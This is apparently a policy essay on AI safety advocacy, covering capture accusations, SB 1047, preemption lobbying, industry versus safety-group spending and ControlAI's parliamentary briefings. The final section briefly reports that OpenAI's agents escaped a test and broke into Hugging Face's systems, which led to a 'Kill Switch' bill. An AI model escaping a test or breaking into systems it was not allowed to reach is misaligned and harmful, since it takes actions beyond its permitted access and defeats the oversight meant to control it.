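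Amodei had recognized the legal problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to cover safety conversations. Altman said the companies didn't need to wait for one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse". Hawley, who had backed licensing in 2023, told a Senate hearing "there is no world" in which he would grant it. An advocate can't assume that a senator who wants strict rules for AI companies will also trust them to coordinate.

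### What capture looks like in practice

Sacks and Andreessen worry that companies will get too much regulation passed, while people who study AI policy more often worry about too little. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with experts, conducted in January and February of that year. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer but nobody then employed by a developer of general-purpose models. The paper defines capture as industry influence that leads to a policy that harms the public interest, so lobbying for a good rule doesn't count.

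Most interviewees feared that industry would bring about weak rules or none. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those experts doubted that it was happening. One said that developers hadn't yet turned their products into a successful business. That reason is out of date. Kahn cites a report that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026. The other, an economist, said regulatory barriers were irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". A rule that cost $20 million would add 2% to the cost of a billion-dollar run.

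The former congressional staffer said that a large company can gain from regulation more subtly by asking the government to require what it already does. The company then has nothing new to pay for, while its competitors must catch up. Experts in 15 interviews mentioned agenda-setting, which includes steering officials towards some problems and away from others. Several thought that companies' voluntary safety policies, such as Anthropic's, were setting the terms for later laws. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that this is easy in AI because officials who know they lack expertise ask the people who have it, many of whom work for the dominant companies.

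Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. The sample was small, and the lead researcher held a fellowship at RAND, which critics of AI safety accuse of helping the leading companies. But a larger study by researchers with no such connection supports the same conclusion. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, identified 249 instances of capture in 100 news stories about the EU AI Act negotiations and three global AI summits. The most common justifications were that "regulation stifles innovation" and that rules are "red tape", according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*.

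Even some opponents of AI regulation doubt that technology companies want it as a barrier to competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, says the industry is "remarkably unlikely" to have lobbied for such barriers in recent decades.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, is a good test of the capture argument because the companies had to take positions on a specific text. The bill covered only models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train, along with modified versions that cost over $10 million to make. It would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors.

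The cost condition matters because computing gets cheaper. If its price halved every two years, a training run that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost $25 million in 2028. A limit based only on the number of calculations would then apply to much smaller companies, but under SB 1047 they would have remained exempt.

If the bill had served the leading AI companies, they would be expected to support it, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic first asked for changes, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, whose AI company would have had to comply, supported it. A defender of the capture argument could say that OpenAI preferred federal rules because it had more influence in Washington, and that may be true. But if a company's opposition and its support are both treated as evidence of capture, no position it takes could count against the charge.

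Start-ups had some reason to worry even though the bill exempted them. Many build products on open-weight models such as Meta's Llama. If fear of a lawsuit had stopped Meta from releasing its next model, these start-ups would have depended more on OpenAI and Google. According to Techdirt, the bill surprised the founders and academics who organised against it. Its supporters might therefore have avoided some of this opposition by consulting them earlier.

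In August 2024, legislators adopted several changes to the bill that Anthropic had suggested. They dropped a planned state agency for advanced models, removed criminal penalties for false statements, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anyone who preferred the original bill could call this regulatory capture, but it would be the kind that Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared, in which a company gets a rule weakened.

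The bill's supporters also gave critics a conflict of interest to attack. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's official sponsors. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools. Gray Swan launched publicly in July 2024, while the legislature was still considering the bill. Critics said he could profit from the audits that his organisation was asking the state to require. He gave up his shares and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same. There is no good evidence that he supported the bill for money, but he could have given up the shares before the launch, and the story had spread by the time he did.

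The bill's opponents had financial interests too. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* points out that Newsom's working group on AI, whose report shaped SB 53, included the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li. She runs a start-up worth $1 billion that Andreessen's firm has backed.

Newsom's complaint that the bill ignored smaller models was nearly the reverse of the capture argument. An advocate who proposes exempting small companies to satisfy someone like Raji therefore needs an answer for someone like Newsom. One answer is to exempt small companies only from expensive duties, such as audits, and still require them to do what costs little, such as reporting a serious incident.

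### Lobbying to override state laws

The leading companies have been more united on preemption. OpenAI, Meta, Google and IBM have all urged Washington to pass national rules that would limit state regulation, according to a Politico report quoted by Lawfare. Andreessen's firm has done the same.

Small companies can also benefit from a single national rule. If ten states each passed a different rule that cost $2 million a year to follow, a start-up with $50 million in sales would have to spend $20 million a year. A single national rule would spare it most of that expense. But if the national rule is much weaker than the state laws it replaces, the largest companies save money while the public loses protection.

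Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, calling it "too blunt", though its own draft bill of October 2026 would have overridden many state rules. It can be hard to judge whether a federal framework is worth its limits on state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for advanced AI proposed so far, but thought its limits on state laws would make it harmful overall unless Congress changed them.

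This record supports the fear of weak regulation more than the fear that licences will protect a cartel. Altman asked for licensing in 2023, but the companies have since worked together more consistently to limit state rules than to obtain federal licences.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

A related charge is that warnings about extinction help the companies by drawing attention away from harm their products already cause. Eight California Democrats in the US House made a version of this charge when they urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, complaining that the bill concentrated on "extreme misuse scenarios" and neglected problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. The New Republic replied that California already had laws against discrimination in hiring and some kinds of deepfake.

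In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with tobacco companies. Tobacco executives responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI executives, he argues, talk about future catastrophes instead, which makes discrimination and disinformation seem minor and the companies seem like the only ones able to control AI. He notes that in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated that year's warning about extinction and moments later praised the American companies' voluntary rules, and that she later pushed to weaken the AI Act.

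The order of events doesn't show that the warning made her change her position. Companies and national governments gave her plenty of other reasons to weaken the Act. Kayser-Bril also treats the pause letter of March 2023 as part of the companies' strategy, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments testing whether warnings about extinction make people less worried about present harms. The 10,800 participants, in the United States and Britain, read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits, then said how much various risks concerned them. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about problems such as bias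 and misinformation. In every group, present harms worried people more than extinction did.

Hoes doesn't seem to have wanted to defend AI safety advocates. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that she called their concern "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. She stated the conclusion cautiously in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

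The experiments measured what ordinary people felt after reading a few headlines, so they can't settle whether the warnings draw Congress's attention away from other AI harms. A person can worry about two things at once, but a committee that devotes its only AI hearing of the month to biological weapons can't use it to examine hiring software. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that advocates feel they "get one shot" before Congress loses interest. Researchers could test his concern by counting hearings and bills on discrimination, privacy and fraud before and after the warnings of 2023, and comparing them with those on other technology issues.

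Technology companies and investors have often opposed both rules aimed at extinction risk and rules aimed at present harms. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, quote a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen that lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "social responsibility" as "The Enemy". Arnold and Toner argue that people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms have helped industry lobbyists by attacking each other. They propose that both groups support outside audits, public records of AI incidents, and clear rules on who pays when AI causes harm. Both worked at a Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy largely funded, so some critics of present harms may not regard them as neutral mediators.

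### How an unprepared advocate makes the charges stick

Suppose a volunteer asks a House member's legislative assistant to support licences for "powerful AI". She asks whether a company with 12 employees in the district would need one, and he doesn't know. She asks who funds his group, and he says "a foundation". That evening she finds that the foundation is Coefficient Giving, whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. The volunteer may never have met anyone from Anthropic, but he was vague about his group's connection to it while proposing a rule that could hurt a small company.

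Some public proposals have had the same fault. Techdirt reports that the Campaign for AI Safety wanted to prohibit models more capable than GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Siméon Campos of the nonprofit SaferAI proposed setting the limit at the first version of Llama. Much smaller companies can now build models that good, so people worried about start-ups had a fair objection to these limits.

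The volunteer could have named the funder and its donor's investment at the start. He could also have proposed a threshold for company size or training cost, and checked whether any company in the district would exceed it. Knowing which leading companies opposed the bill would have helped too. If she was more worried about fraud or discrimination, he could have offered an incident-reporting rule that also covered those.

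None of this would stop Sacks, who was still accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture ten months after Amodei pointed to the exemption in SB 53. But an assistant who hears the accusation can check the bill's revenue threshold much faster than she can work out anyone's motives.

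## How safety groups' political spending compares with the industry's

David Sacks also accuses AI safety advocates of buying public opinion, and in November 2025 he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Roytburg (2025) in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Advocates say almost the reverse. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, said in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". There are figures to support both claims because Sacks is counting charitable grants and Steinhauser is counting lobbying and campaign donations.

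### What each kind of figure counts

Comparisons of the two sides draw on five kinds of spending:

- Registered lobbying is what an organisation reports spending on contact with federal officials and on preparing for it. It leaves out research, public campaigns and staff who fall below the registration thresholds. It also doesn't separate subjects, so Meta's total includes lobbying that has nothing to do with AI.
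- Charitable grants pay for research, training and advocacy. Many have no connection with legislation, and grant totals leave out similar work that companies pay for themselves.
- Fellowship money usually comes from grants, so anyone who adds Horizon's budget to its donors' grants counts the same dollars twice.
- Super PAC spending usually means advertisements, mailings and texts for or against federal candidates. It leaves out state races, office costs and money that a committee has raised but not used.
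- Advertising about issues often appears in no total at all. For example, Build American AI, a nonprofit that opposes strict AI rules, ran undisclosed influencer advertisements on TikTok and Instagram, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026).

Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors, because it is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit. Trade associations don't have to either. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (2026) gives the example of the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include Meta, Microsoft and IBM, and concludes that companies certainly spend more on elections than the published totals show.

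### Why published totals disagree

Two networks of super PACs account for most of the election money. Leading the Future, which wants a single federal framework in place of stricter state laws, started in August 2025 with money from Marc Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It works through Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. Public First started a few months later to oppose it, as Sledge (2026) describes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. The nonprofit Public First Action backs both its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and its Republican arm, Defending Our Values PAC.

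Both networks file public reports, but trackers get different totals from them. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* puts the Leading the Future network's spending on candidates at $36.0 million by 11 November 2026. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* gives $37.6 million, mainly because it includes Building the Future, a committee that began advertising for supporters of data centres in mid-October. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, gives just over $29 million. That nearly matches what the network spent in favour of candidates, so the figure apparently omits $8.2 million it spent against Alex Bores, a candidate in New York.

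Counting transfers between committees can inflate a network's spending total. Leading the Future raises most of its network's money and passes it on to the other committees. PaidForPolitics excludes $47.0 million of gifts to other committees from its total. With them included, the network would appear to have spent $83 million, more than the $80.8 million it raised.

The fundraising totals that groups announce can be higher than the amounts in their election filings. Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates, including nonprofits, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026). Its election filings for that year showed $50.8 million (Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026)). The rest may be nonprofit donations or promises, and outsiders can't check it.

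The comparison also depends on when the spending was counted. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article from earlier in the campaign, reported that the safety side had spent $602,208 supporting Bores, a figure that eventually reached about $15 million. The article also compared different kinds of spending, setting technology companies' lobbying (more than $100 million in 2025) against the safety side's PAC spending.

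Lobbying totals also conflict. POGO reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second, which implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter. But *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spent $3.17 million in the second quarter and that Anthropic, at about $2 million, outspent Nvidia, which would put the three companies' total below $5.2 million. Double counting may explain the gap. Outside lobbying firms file their own reports, and a company's report should already include what it paid them, so a tally that adds the two counts some money twice.

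Analysts disagree about whether to count Anthropic with the industry or with safety groups. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic's donations in its total of more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* traces $207 million to the AI industry, including $42 million for Donald Trump and $15.4 million for Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports stricter rules. PaidForPolitics lists Anthropic's own PAC with those of other technology companies but puts Public First on the side of stronger regulation.

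### The latest figures

Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* cites a count of $50.9 million in lobbying by OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company in 2025. *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, from the Norwegian site digi.no, repeats Financial Times figures for the first half of 2026. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives Meta's lobbying figures for the third quarter. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, covers the super PACs that Meta set up, mainly for state races.

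| Organisation | Registered lobbying, 2025 | Registered lobbying, 2026 | Election money, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety nonprofits | No published total | No published total | Charities may not support candidates |
| Anthropic | About $3 million | $3.5 million (January–June) | $62,000 from its PAC, and $3.2 million from staff to Public First's super PACs |
| OpenAI | About $3 million | $2.2 million (January–June) | None as a company, but $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman to Leading the Future |
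| Meta | $26 million | $5.9 million (July–September) | $65 million put into two super PACs, most of it apparently unspent |
| Google | $16.5 million | About $6.5 million (January–June) | $893,000 from its PAC |
| Microsoft | Probably about $10 million | About $5 million (January–June) | $587,000 from its PAC |
| Nvidia | About $5 million | Under $2 million (April–June), by Stan's count | None in these trackers |
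| Public First and affiliates | Not counted here | Not counted here | $26.8 million spent on candidates |
| Leading the Future and affiliates | Not counted here | Not counted here | $36.0 million spent on candidates |
| Innovation Council Action | Not counted here | Not counted here | Claims $100 million, with none recorded by mid-June 2026 |

Innovation Council Action is a pro-Trump group that Sacks endorsed when it launched in March 2026. Almost three months later, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no election spending by the group in federal or state records. The group had posted a YouTube video, which had 15 views. As a 501(c)(4), it doesn't have to report how much it has raised until it files its annual tax return.

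Anthropic has made its largest contribution, at least $20 million, to Public First Action on condition that the money isn't spent on elections, so it doesn't fit any category in this comparison.

### The large totals on the safety side

Sacks took his $1 billion figure from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. She counts what a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, have given over the years to study or reduce that risk. Her map includes university laboratories as well as lobbying groups. A grant to a laboratory that studies how models work isn't political spending, and the $500 million that FTX put into Anthropic was an investment, so a total that includes either exaggerates what donors spent on persuasion.

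Sacks calls the safety donors' spending "propaganda money". As evidence that it worked, he cites polls in which 83% of people in China but only 39% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, though other differences between the two countries could explain the gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears these donors paid to spread. Extinction ranks last among the public's worries about AI, and it would presumably rank higher if the campaign had worked as Sacks describes.

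The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, gives a figure nearly six times larger. In *The $43 Billion Machine*, it says that effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic have already deployed $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. Pledges make up about 87% of the combined total. The $5.9 billion covers six years, or almost $1 billion a year, which is close to what the largest effective altruist funder now gives annually to all its causes.

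The report puts political giving at $611 million, or about 10% of the $5.9 billion, and says that 99.8% of it went to one side of politics. This is mostly evidence that the donors prefer Democrats, whom they would have had many reasons to support without AI. The group's press release nevertheless describes the whole $5.9 billion as support for "Democrats and left-wing causes". After the New York Post repeated the figures, *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, called the newspaper's account "deceptive even for them".

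The third total comes from an essay in Compact by William Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank. He wrote that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism deployed $1.25 billion in 2025, but he didn't name them or break the total down. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says the organization alone directed over $1 billion that year, across all its causes. GiveWell committed $418 million, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). If Thibeau's total includes GiveWell, as much as a third of it may have gone to work such as preventing malaria.

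*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* credits Coefficient Giving with about $1 billion in 2025, GiveWell with $490 million and Founders Pledge with $180 million. The total of about $1.67 billion counts some money twice, because Coefficient Giving donates through GiveWell and both report those donations.

None of the three totals separates AI policy from everything else. According to Longterm Wiki, which is machine-written and therefore a weak source, about $336 million, or 12%, of what Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have given went to AI safety, including technical research. But the site also lists their total giving as $4 billion, which would make the share closer to 8%.

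The critics have a point about future spending. If 1% of the $37.8 billion in pledges went to AI policy, that would be $378 million, over three times what the two super PAC networks have reported raising.

### Three comparisons

The industry spends far more than safety groups on registered lobbying. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Nvidia spent $50.9 million in 2025. Nobody appears to have added up the safety nonprofits' filings, but if the nonprofits spent $5 million, the most that five charities could spend under the usual formula, the four companies outspent them by about ten to one. If the nonprofits spent $2 million, the ratio would be about 25 to one.

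Companies also hire more AI lobbyists than safety groups do. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) found that companies and their trade groups hired 82% of the lobbyists who reported working on AI in 2025, counting a lobbyist once for each client. Unions, universities and advocacy groups hired the other 18%, and safety groups are only a small part of that. But the corporate side includes Walmart and the American Hospital Association, which may have no position on catastrophic risk, and most of these lobbyists also work on other subjects.

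The two sides are much closer in election spending. Leading the Future's $36.0 million is only 1.3 times Public First's $26.8 million, so Steinhauser's remark is wrong about elections, and any staffer who had followed the Bores race would have known it. The safety side spent nearly twice as much for Bores as Leading the Future spent against him, though he still lost the June primary. Excluding that race, Leading the Future's spending lead would be 2.4 to one. It could also have spent far more, since it still had $34 million in late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis.

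Safety groups don't always support politicians who share their main concern. Public First's network spent $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, who dismissed existential risks as science fiction in 2023, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

Comparing all influence spending takes more guesswork. The industry's total is about $407 million, counting $102 million for two years of lobbying at the 2025 rate, the $140 million that Leading the Future claimed to have raised by April 2026 (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)), Meta's $65 million and Innovation Council Action's $100 million. The safety side's total is the $80 million that Public First Action says it has raised (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)), plus some share of two years of Thibeau's $1.25 billion.

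The table shows how many dollars the industry spent for every dollar spent on the safety side. Moving Anthropic from one side to the other shifts its lobbying spending, its gift to Public First Action and its employees' donations to super PACs, where a comparison includes them.

| What the comparison includes | Anthropic with safety groups | Anthropic left out | Anthropic with industry |
|---|---|---|---|
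| Registered lobbying, 2025 | $6.40 | $10.20 | $10.80 |
| Election spending, 2025–26 | $1.30 | $1.50 | $1.70 |
| All influence, if 5% of the grants concern AI policy | $1.90 | $2.20 | $2.40 |
| All influence, if 25% of the grants concern AI policy | $0.60 | $0.60 | $0.60 |

Excluding Anthropic, the two sides' spending would be equal if about 14% of the grants concerned AI policy. If Longterm Wiki is even roughly right, the true share is probably lower, which would mean the industry spends more. But the $100 million from Innovation Council Action may never materialise, and without it the $2.20 in the third row falls to about $1.70. The calculation also leaves out trade associations, issue advertising, and the research and fellowships that companies fund, which would raise the industry's total. An advocate who needs a figure for a meeting should use lobbying or election spending, and say which.

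Whether Anthropic is counted with the safety groups or with the industry matters most for lobbying, where the safety nonprofits spend so little that another $3 million makes a big difference. In elections, the choice matters little if analysts reclassify only the donations they can trace to Anthropic's staff. But if they treat all of Public First as Anthropic's project, the industry is paying for both sides and the safety nonprofits have spent nothing on elections.

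### Why a group can be outspent and still look bankrolled

When The Dossier attacked Humans First as astroturf, it pointed to the $12 million that the Center for AI Safety had received from Coefficient Giving. The accusation was about who paid for the group and whether it had said so, so it would not have helped the Center to reply that Meta spends twice as much on lobbying in a single year. The size of an organization's budget doesn't show whether it depends on one donor or is open about whom it represents.

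Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and the Brockmans gave $75 million of the $80.8 million that Leading the Future's network raised, or 93%. But a staffer who hears from an investor's super PAC already knows what the investor wants. A safety nonprofit asks her to believe that it has no such interest, so it could lose more credibility if she learns about a large donor from someone else.

Public First is vulnerable here because Public First Action won't name the donors behind most of its super PACs' money. The three super PACs had raised about $29.7 million by the end of September 2026, not counting transfers among themselves, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, *Defending Our Values PAC* and *Public First*. About $24.3 million of that, or 82%, came from Public First Action. Anthropic's gift can't go towards elections, so other donors must have supplied that money.

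Transformer had criticised this way of hiding donors when the sum was only $5.5 million, in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. The article noted that "Accountability and Transparency" was the first AI issue on Public First Action's website, and that Leading the Future's super PAC disclosed all its donors. Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000 openly, told Transformer that the practice "seems pretty standard". It is standard in Washington, but a group that asks AI companies to be more open will find that defence harder to use.

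Leading the Future also has problems with candour. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that AI super PACs promoted a Utah Democrat as someone who "fought back against MAGA" and a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future supported both men. The network's largest bet of the general election, Senate candidate Darline Graham of South Carolina, lost, as did most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

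Concentrated funding also makes it harder for a staffer to interpret agreement among safety groups. Ten endorsements of a bill are impressive if the groups studied it separately. But if one foundation funds all ten, and chose them partly because they shared its view of AI, she learns little from the tenth endorsement that she didn't learn from the first.

Finding more donors would reduce that problem but raise the chance of a scandal. Suppose each donor has a 5% chance of a serious scandal in any year. A group with one donor then has a 5% chance of losing all its money and its reputation together, as some of FTX's grantees nearly did. A group with ten independent donors is very unlikely to lose all its funding at once, but it has a 40% chance that at least one of them will embarrass it that year.

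## Whether poor advocacy has set the cause back

AI safety advocates have overstated their claims, left donors off their websites and misjudged Congress, and their opponents have used all of this against them. That doesn't show that governments have done less about AI risk as a result.

### What would count as damage

The best evidence would be a case in which a policymaker trusted AI safety advocates, caught one of them in an error, and then trusted the others less. Researchers could look for such cases by asking the same staffers about the same groups every six months. They could also look for bills that lost a sponsor because of something an advocate said. In either case, they would have to rule out other explanations, since legislators drop bills for many reasons. Nobody appears to have published a study of either kind.

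Two episodes come close to showing that poor advocacy has set the cause back. The six signatories of the House Science Committee's December 2023 letter doubted a whole field's research, partly because of a RAND report. But nobody recorded how much they had trusted the field before, and the committee went on supporting the AI Safety Institute. After Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October 2026, the company's partial retreat increased distrust in Washington, but that distrust was directed at Anthropic, and some of the draft's sharpest critics were AI safety advocates.

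The Great American AI Act lost support, as safety groups wanted. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), apparently because it would have frozen state laws. The groups may have made a strategic mistake in opposing it, but that isn't evidence that legislators had stopped listening to them.

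### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI raises the risk of extinction in every briefing, so it should know by now whether such warnings usually repel legislators. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes her first months as a ControlAI adviser. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, she briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians. Just over a third were from the House of Commons, a similar share were from the House of Lords, and the rest were from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

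*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) reports that ControlAI had 125 signatures on its statement by 5 May 2026. About three full-time advisers had collected them in 16 months, starting with no contacts in Parliament. About 48.5% of the politicians who didn't already support the campaign when they met ControlAI went on to sign.

lgonza compares this record with eight other British campaigns and puts it at or near the top for speed. ControlAI gained about 94 signatories a year, while Zero Hour, a climate campaign, gained about 45. The result looks less exceptional for the House of Commons alone. Only about 46 of ControlAI's signatories were MPs, or roughly 35 a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in 12 months. It had big advantages, however, including a subject that voters already knew and Boris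 Johnson's support within ten days.

The statement is also easier to sign than a declaration that AI might kill everyone. It mentions extinction only in reporting that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives consider the risk a global priority, which is true whether or not the signatory agrees with them. It does include the claim that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". But signatories ask the government to keep an existing promise to regulate the most powerful systems, so members of the governing party could sign without opposing their own leaders.

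All these figures come from ControlAI. Members of a volunteer community that ControlAI staff helped to found wrote the comparison and let ControlAI comment on a draft, and they disclose both facts. The bigger gap is that nobody has interviewed the half of legislators who didn't sign. Some may have liked the briefing but avoided pledges, and others may have decided never to meet an AI safety group again. Out of every 100 briefings, ControlAI would gain about 48 supporters. If one newly hostile legislator does as much harm as three supporters do good, the briefings would do harm overall only if more than 16 of the other 52 legislators became hostile. That seems unlikely, but a short anonymous survey could settle it.

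Signatures are also a poor measure of power. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, British ministers held at least 530 meetings on AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. In March 2026 a ControlAI supporter in the Commons proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres in an emergency. It had 11 co-sponsors, but by May the House hadn't considered it.

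The British results may not carry over to Washington. ControlAI's American team, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff, reached more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months and met 18 members of Congress. lgonza gives no sign-up rate for them. In Britain, García Martínez held only eight meetings with staffers alone, whereas most advocates in Washington meet staffers first and may never meet a member of Congress.

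### Do warnings of extinction persuade people?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to get people to act, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The paper suggests that existential risk messages did worst because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

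This is a good reason not to build a mass campaign around extinction, but it isn't evidence that raising the subject discredits people, because a message can fail to persuade an audience without making them distrust the speaker. The test also predates the summer of 2026, when a model's escape became front-page news.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a very different experiment, which surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew least about the subject changed their minds most. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority.

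The audience was not typical, since its median estimate was 50% before anyone spoke, compared with 5% among AI researchers in the 2023 survey. The study had no comparison group, and nobody knows whether the change lasted a month. Still, a briefing for a legislator is more like a long discussion than a short advertisement, so the Harvard result may be the better guide to ControlAI's work. Neither study measured whether people trusted the speakers more or less afterwards, which is what an advocate worried about credibility most needs to know.

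### Do radical groups hurt moderate ones?

Sociologists have studied a similar question about protest movements. A radical group might make a whole movement look unreasonable, or it might make the movement's moderate groups look sensible by comparison. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this with 2,772 people in two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change.

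In the climate experiment, participants first read about a group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it organised peaceful marches, and others that its activists damaged property and threw stones at oil workers' cars. Its goals varied too, from phasing out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years to ending all use of them within one year. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

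The radical tactics made people dislike the group that used them but increased support for the moderate group. Average support for the moderate group was 73.2 out of 100 among people who had read about the stone-throwing and 69.3 among those who had read about the marches. This effect is small, about 0.14 standard deviations, and the effect in the animal rights experiment was almost exactly the same size. Radical goals made little difference in either experiment.

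Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* found something similar outside the laboratory. It surveyed 1,415 people before and after the British group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, London's orbital motorway, for a week. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose, though there were also signs of polarisation.

On this evidence, a group that peacefully lobbies for a ban on superintelligence should do little harm to one that wants incident reporting. But the experiments made the groups easy to contrast, because participants read about two clearly separate organisations within minutes of each other. Simpson and colleagues warn that opponents could weaken or even reverse the effect by persuading people that the two groups are one. Critics of AI safety often claim this, and the groups' shared donors make the claim easier to believe. The participants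 were also members of the public, and policymakers' staff might react differently, particularly if the radical group had shouted at their colleagues.

The movement's most extreme case came on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk. Transformer reported that he had posted 34 messages on a public forum run by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful models. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. No legislator appears to have withdrawn support for an AI safety measure because of the attack, and within four months Congress had several new bills before it.

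### What happened between July and November 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day.

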